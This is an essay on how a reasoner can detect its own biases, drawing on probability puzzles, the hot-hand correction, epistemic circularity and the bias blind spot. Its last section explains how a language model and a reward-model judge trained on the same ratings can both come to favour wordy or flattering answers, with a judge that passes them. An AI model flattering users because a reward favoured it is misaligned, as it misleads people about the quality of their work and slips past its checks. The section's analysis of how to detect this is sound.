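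The two arguments may be equally persuasive, but a calculation can show which is right. Suppose a fair coin lands heads ten times and is then tossed 1,000 more times. With no extra tails to offset the early run, the expected total is 10 + 500 heads in 1,010 tosses, or about 50.5 percent. With 10,000 more tosses instead, it is 5,010 heads in 10,010, or about 50.05 percent. The expected share approaches one half because the ten early heads become a smaller fraction of the total, even without extra tails.

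So reflection can stop in the wrong place, but it doesn't have to stay there. Stich and Nisbett also admit that some of their cases rest on anecdotes and on guesses about what careful study would find. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that people use bad rules than for the claim that people would keep those rules after thinking hard.

Stich and Nisbett suggest that people can appeal to experts, whose reflection carries more weight than their own. In their final account, calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. They first considered defining a justified rule as one that experts accept on reflection, but then anyone who said "the experts are wrong about this rule" would contradict themselves, which seems too harsh.

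A biased agent may choose biased authorities, so the second step of the argument applies here too. Stich and Nisbett accept that some disputes over whom to trust cannot be resolved rationally, and compare them to political disputes.

### When the experts have the wrong standard

Experts can also find a bias where there is none. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) accuses researchers of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic errors in behaviour that contains only noise or no demonstrable error.

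In one of his examples, John tosses a fair coin four times, and the question is whether he is more likely to get three heads in a row (HHH) or two heads followed by a tail (HHT) somewhere in the sequence. Most people say HHT, and they are right, because HHT appears in four of the 16 possible sequences and HHH in only three. Researchers called this answer a fallacy because any three particular tosses are equally likely to come out HHH or HHT.

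Each string occurs four times across the 16 sequences, but HHHH contains HHH twice, so fewer sequences contain HHH at least once. The intuition is therefore right about whether a string will appear, but it fails for the third toss after two heads, which is still equally likely to be heads or tails. Gigerenzer accepts that expecting a tail there is a real fallacy.

A similar oversight affected research on basketball. Players and coaches believe in the "hot hand", a spell in which a player is more likely than usual to score. In 1985, Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players take 100 shots each. They reported that, for all but one player, hits and misses were about equally common after three hits in a row, as they expected if there was no hot hand. They called the belief an illusion. When coaches and players still disagreed, some behavioural economists took this as a sign of how powerful the illusion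 was.

The standard was slightly wrong, as one can see by imagining a player who hits half their shots purely by chance and takes four. Only six of the 16 possible sequences include a shot that follows two hits. Writing H for a hit and T for a miss, the share of such shots that are hits is:

- HHHH: 1
- HHHT: 1/2
- THHH: 1
- HHTH, HHTT and THHT: 0

The average over these six sequences is (1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6, or about 0.42. A researcher who averages such shares should therefore expect 0.42 from a player with no hot hand. Players who average 0.50 do better after a streak than chance predicts. The shortfall from 0.50 depends on the number of shots and the length of the streak, but it also occurs in longer records. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for it, about three decades after the original study, they found that a hot hand raised players' success by 11 percentage points.

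For those decades, researchers' standard supported their conclusion, and they attributed disagreement to other people's bias. But the standard didn't prevent a correction, which came from counting sequences, a method that both sides accept.

Gigerenzer's charge is less persuasive as an objection to the whole field. Kahneman and Tversky answered an earlier version of it in *On the reality of cognitive illusions* (1996), arguing that he had misrepresented their position and that people make large, systematic errors about frequencies as well as single events. Gigerenzer replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that he objects to researchers who impose unnecessarily narrow norms. Collins notes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the exchange concerned only two of the 12 biases in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper.

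Gigerenzer also needs a standard to show that an intuition is sound, and in the coin example he uses probability theory, as his opponents do. His examples show that researchers can apply the theory to the wrong question, but those examples don't make the inference from the treatment table any better.

### Checking a faculty by using it

Counting sequences is itself a use of reason, so someone who doubted all reasoning would not accept it. The philosopher William Alston examined a similar difficulty for the senses in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). In his example, someone believes on the basis of sight that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Alston can check by looking, but he then relies on sight himself. He could install a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs.

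If he checked many such beliefs and found 97 percent of them true, he might conclude that perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't among his premises, so the argument isn't circular in the most obvious way. But he accepts the premises only because he already trusts his senses in practice.

Alston argues that this need not make the argument worthless. Suppose that seeing a tree is enough to justify believing it is there, as long as nothing suggests otherwise. A person can then have good reason to accept each observation without first proving that sight is reliable, and can use the observations as evidence that it is. The argument can't persuade someone who really distrusts the senses. Alston also accepts that, although we can support any one belief as securely as we like, we can't at the same time prove every assumption we use to support it.

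This is a defence of circular checks when the faculty is in good order, and a person looking for a bias doesn't know whether it is. For them, what matters is whether the check could have failed. A second look at the goldfinch may reveal a yellow leaf, even though it uses the same eyes. The stone labelled on the faulty scale can't reveal a constant error. In terms of odds,

odds of bias after a pass = odds before × P(pass if biased) / P(pass if unbiased).

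If a biased agent and an unbiased one would both certainly pass a check, passing it is no evidence about bias. Suppose instead that a biased agent would pass 80 percent of the time and an unbiased one always would. Someone who starts at even odds should lower the probability of bias to 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, after one pass. After ten passes it would be about 10 percent, but only if the ten checks could fail independently, since repeating the same check adds no evidence.

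### One's own opinion as the measuring stick

Disagreement can fail as another check because people often use their own opinion to interpret it. Suppose a judge scores every gymnast half a point too high, and a colleague scores them correctly. If the judge estimates bias by subtracting their own scores from other people's, the colleague appears half a point too harsh, and the judge's own calculated bias is zero, whatever it really is. Maskelyne likewise subtracted his own times from Kinnebrook's.

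Kelly argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that whether someone seems biased to us depends on what we take the truth to be, and our current beliefs naturally seem true to us. A biased person can therefore see an unbiased one as biased without looking inward. This adds to the psychological explanations of the bias blind spot, since even someone with no wish to flatter themselves would have the same difficulty. In *Bias Defended*, Kelly maintains that an unbiased believer is generally in a better position than a biased one to resist doubts raised by disagreement. That may be true, but it gives little help to an agent trying to find out whether it is biased.

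Ballantyne asks when people may dismiss an opponent as biased. If they could do so just by assuming that their own view is correct and that bias best explains the opponent's mistake, anyone could dismiss every critic, including people who know much more. Ballantyne thinks evidence about the blind spot undermines the premise of a more tempting argument, "I am not biased, so my opponent must be." People who know that introspection tends to clear them of bias need some other reason to believe they are unbiased. Without one, they should be less confident in their own view and in their verdict on the opponent.

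Ballantyne compares them to a pilot, Earhart, who has calculated how much fuel is left while flying above 10,000 feet. At that height, lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning while leaving it feeling sound. Rechecking the calculation won't settle whether Earhart's reasoning is impaired, but an oxygen detector might.

Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested the effect on themselves in a steel chamber as air was pumped out. Two of them planned to stay for an hour at very low pressure. Onlookers saw that they were blue, shaking and hardly able to stand, and let the air back in. One of the scientists protested in a barely legible note that "some bastard has turned tap". His handwriting soon became clear again. Haldane wrote that he had always felt confident of his sanity in the chamber and realised only afterwards that he couldn't have been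 sane.

The pilot still needs her own judgement to read the detector, but reading a dial is easier than calculating fuel, so she may be able to do it when her arithmetic has already failed. How much confidence she should lose before reading it depends on how common the condition is and how badly it affects people. The evidence on the blind spot seldom includes such figures for a particular belief, so it justifies suspicion but not a correction of any definite size.

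### How an agent can escape

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, is optimistic about the problem in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*. He compares the brain to a flawed lens. Unlike mice, whose brains are also flawed, people can learn how their minds distort things and correct for it, even if the distortion remains. The owner of the scale does this when they subtract 20 g from a reading that is still 520 g.

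The correction works only if the part of the mind that makes it doesn't have the same flaw, and often it doesn't. If the same faulty principles governed all of someone's reasoning, they would be as bad at recognising a sound conclusion as at reaching one. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, points out that people are much better at recognising sound conclusions than at reaching them. The doctors who saw their mistake as soon as the researchers pointed it out are an example. For such biases, the third step of the argument is false.

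A bias may also affect one version of a problem but not another. Wason and Johnson-Laird showed people four half-covered cards and asked which ones they had to uncover to test the rule that every card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right half. They needed to uncover the card with a visible circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right, because only these could break the rule. Only 5 of 128 university students got it right. Sometimes the researchers uncovered the second card to reveal a circle on its left. Many people agreed that it broke the rule but insisted that they had needed to see only the first card.

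That looks like a bias in the standard itself. But when the question was whether every sealed envelope had a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. They could have used the envelopes to find their mistake about the circles if they had noticed that the problems were alike. (Other researchers later called this improvement "elusive", so a familiar setting doesn't always help.)

Teaching can have a more lasting effect. Suppose 10 in every 100 people have a disease, and a test detects nine of them but also gives a false alarm for nine of the 90 healthy people. A person who tests positive then has a 9 in 18 chance of being ill. Most people can't work this out from percentages. Gigerenzer reports that a two-hour course in translating percentages into counts like these raised students' correct answers from 10 to 90 percent, and that they did equally well three months later.

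If every part of an agent's reasoning shares the bias, another agent may still be free of it, as the onlookers outside Haldane's chamber were. The biased agent then has to accept the correction, which can be difficult even when it believes what it hears. In an experiment that Stich describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. The researchers then told them the scores were false and showed them the instructions used to assign the scores. Those who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than the others did.

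An agent that no argument would persuade can still learn from the consequences of its mistakes. Someone who shares Coppée's belief about dice can bet on it and lose money. But the mistakes that do the most harm aren't always the ones furthest from the truth. Stich cites experiments in which rats ate food with an unusual flavour and then became ill from radiation. They avoided that flavour afterwards, though the food was harmless. If most illnesses in wild rats also have causes other than the food, this habit usually leads them to avoid harmless food. It could still help them survive, since skipping a good meal is less dangerous than eating poison. A person who learns only from mistakes that hurt them may likewise keep a bias that does them little harm or even benefits them.

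### A judge trained on the same ratings

Developers can accidentally give a language model and the model that judges it the same standard by training both on the same human ratings. If raters slightly prefer longer or flattering answers, the first model learns to write them and the judge learns to reward them.

The study by Juzek and Ward (2025) gives an idea of how small the original preference can be. Its participants chose abstracts with more of the words that chatbots overuse 52.4 percent of the time. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

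1 / (1 + e^−d),

where d is A's score minus B's. A preference of 52.4 percent corresponds to a d of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If training then maximises the score while holding the model close to its earlier version, the best result multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of that hold. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6. A model that used to write both versions equally often would write the wordier one 72 percent of the time.

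A judge that always picks the higher score would choose the wordier of two otherwise equal versions every time. So a slight preference among raters could become a habit in the model and a fixed rule in the judge. This calculation only illustrates how that could happen.

If the model used this judge to check whether its answers had too many of these words, the judge would pass the answers. New raters with the same slight preference wouldn't object much either. A developer could discover the preference by giving the judge pairs of answers that differ only in these words. To find out whether the preference is a mistake, the developer would need a standard that doesn't come from the ratings, such as how well readers understand each version.

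People outside the training process can help find a bias that the reward favors. A judge using the reward that encouraged OpenAI's models to mention goblins would probably have approved of the goblins too, but users had not learned that preference, and some complained about the tone. Users are less likely to complain about flattery, because many of them enjoy it for the same reason the raters did. To detect flattery, a developer would do better to check whether users' work was as good as the model had told them it was than to rely on complaints.
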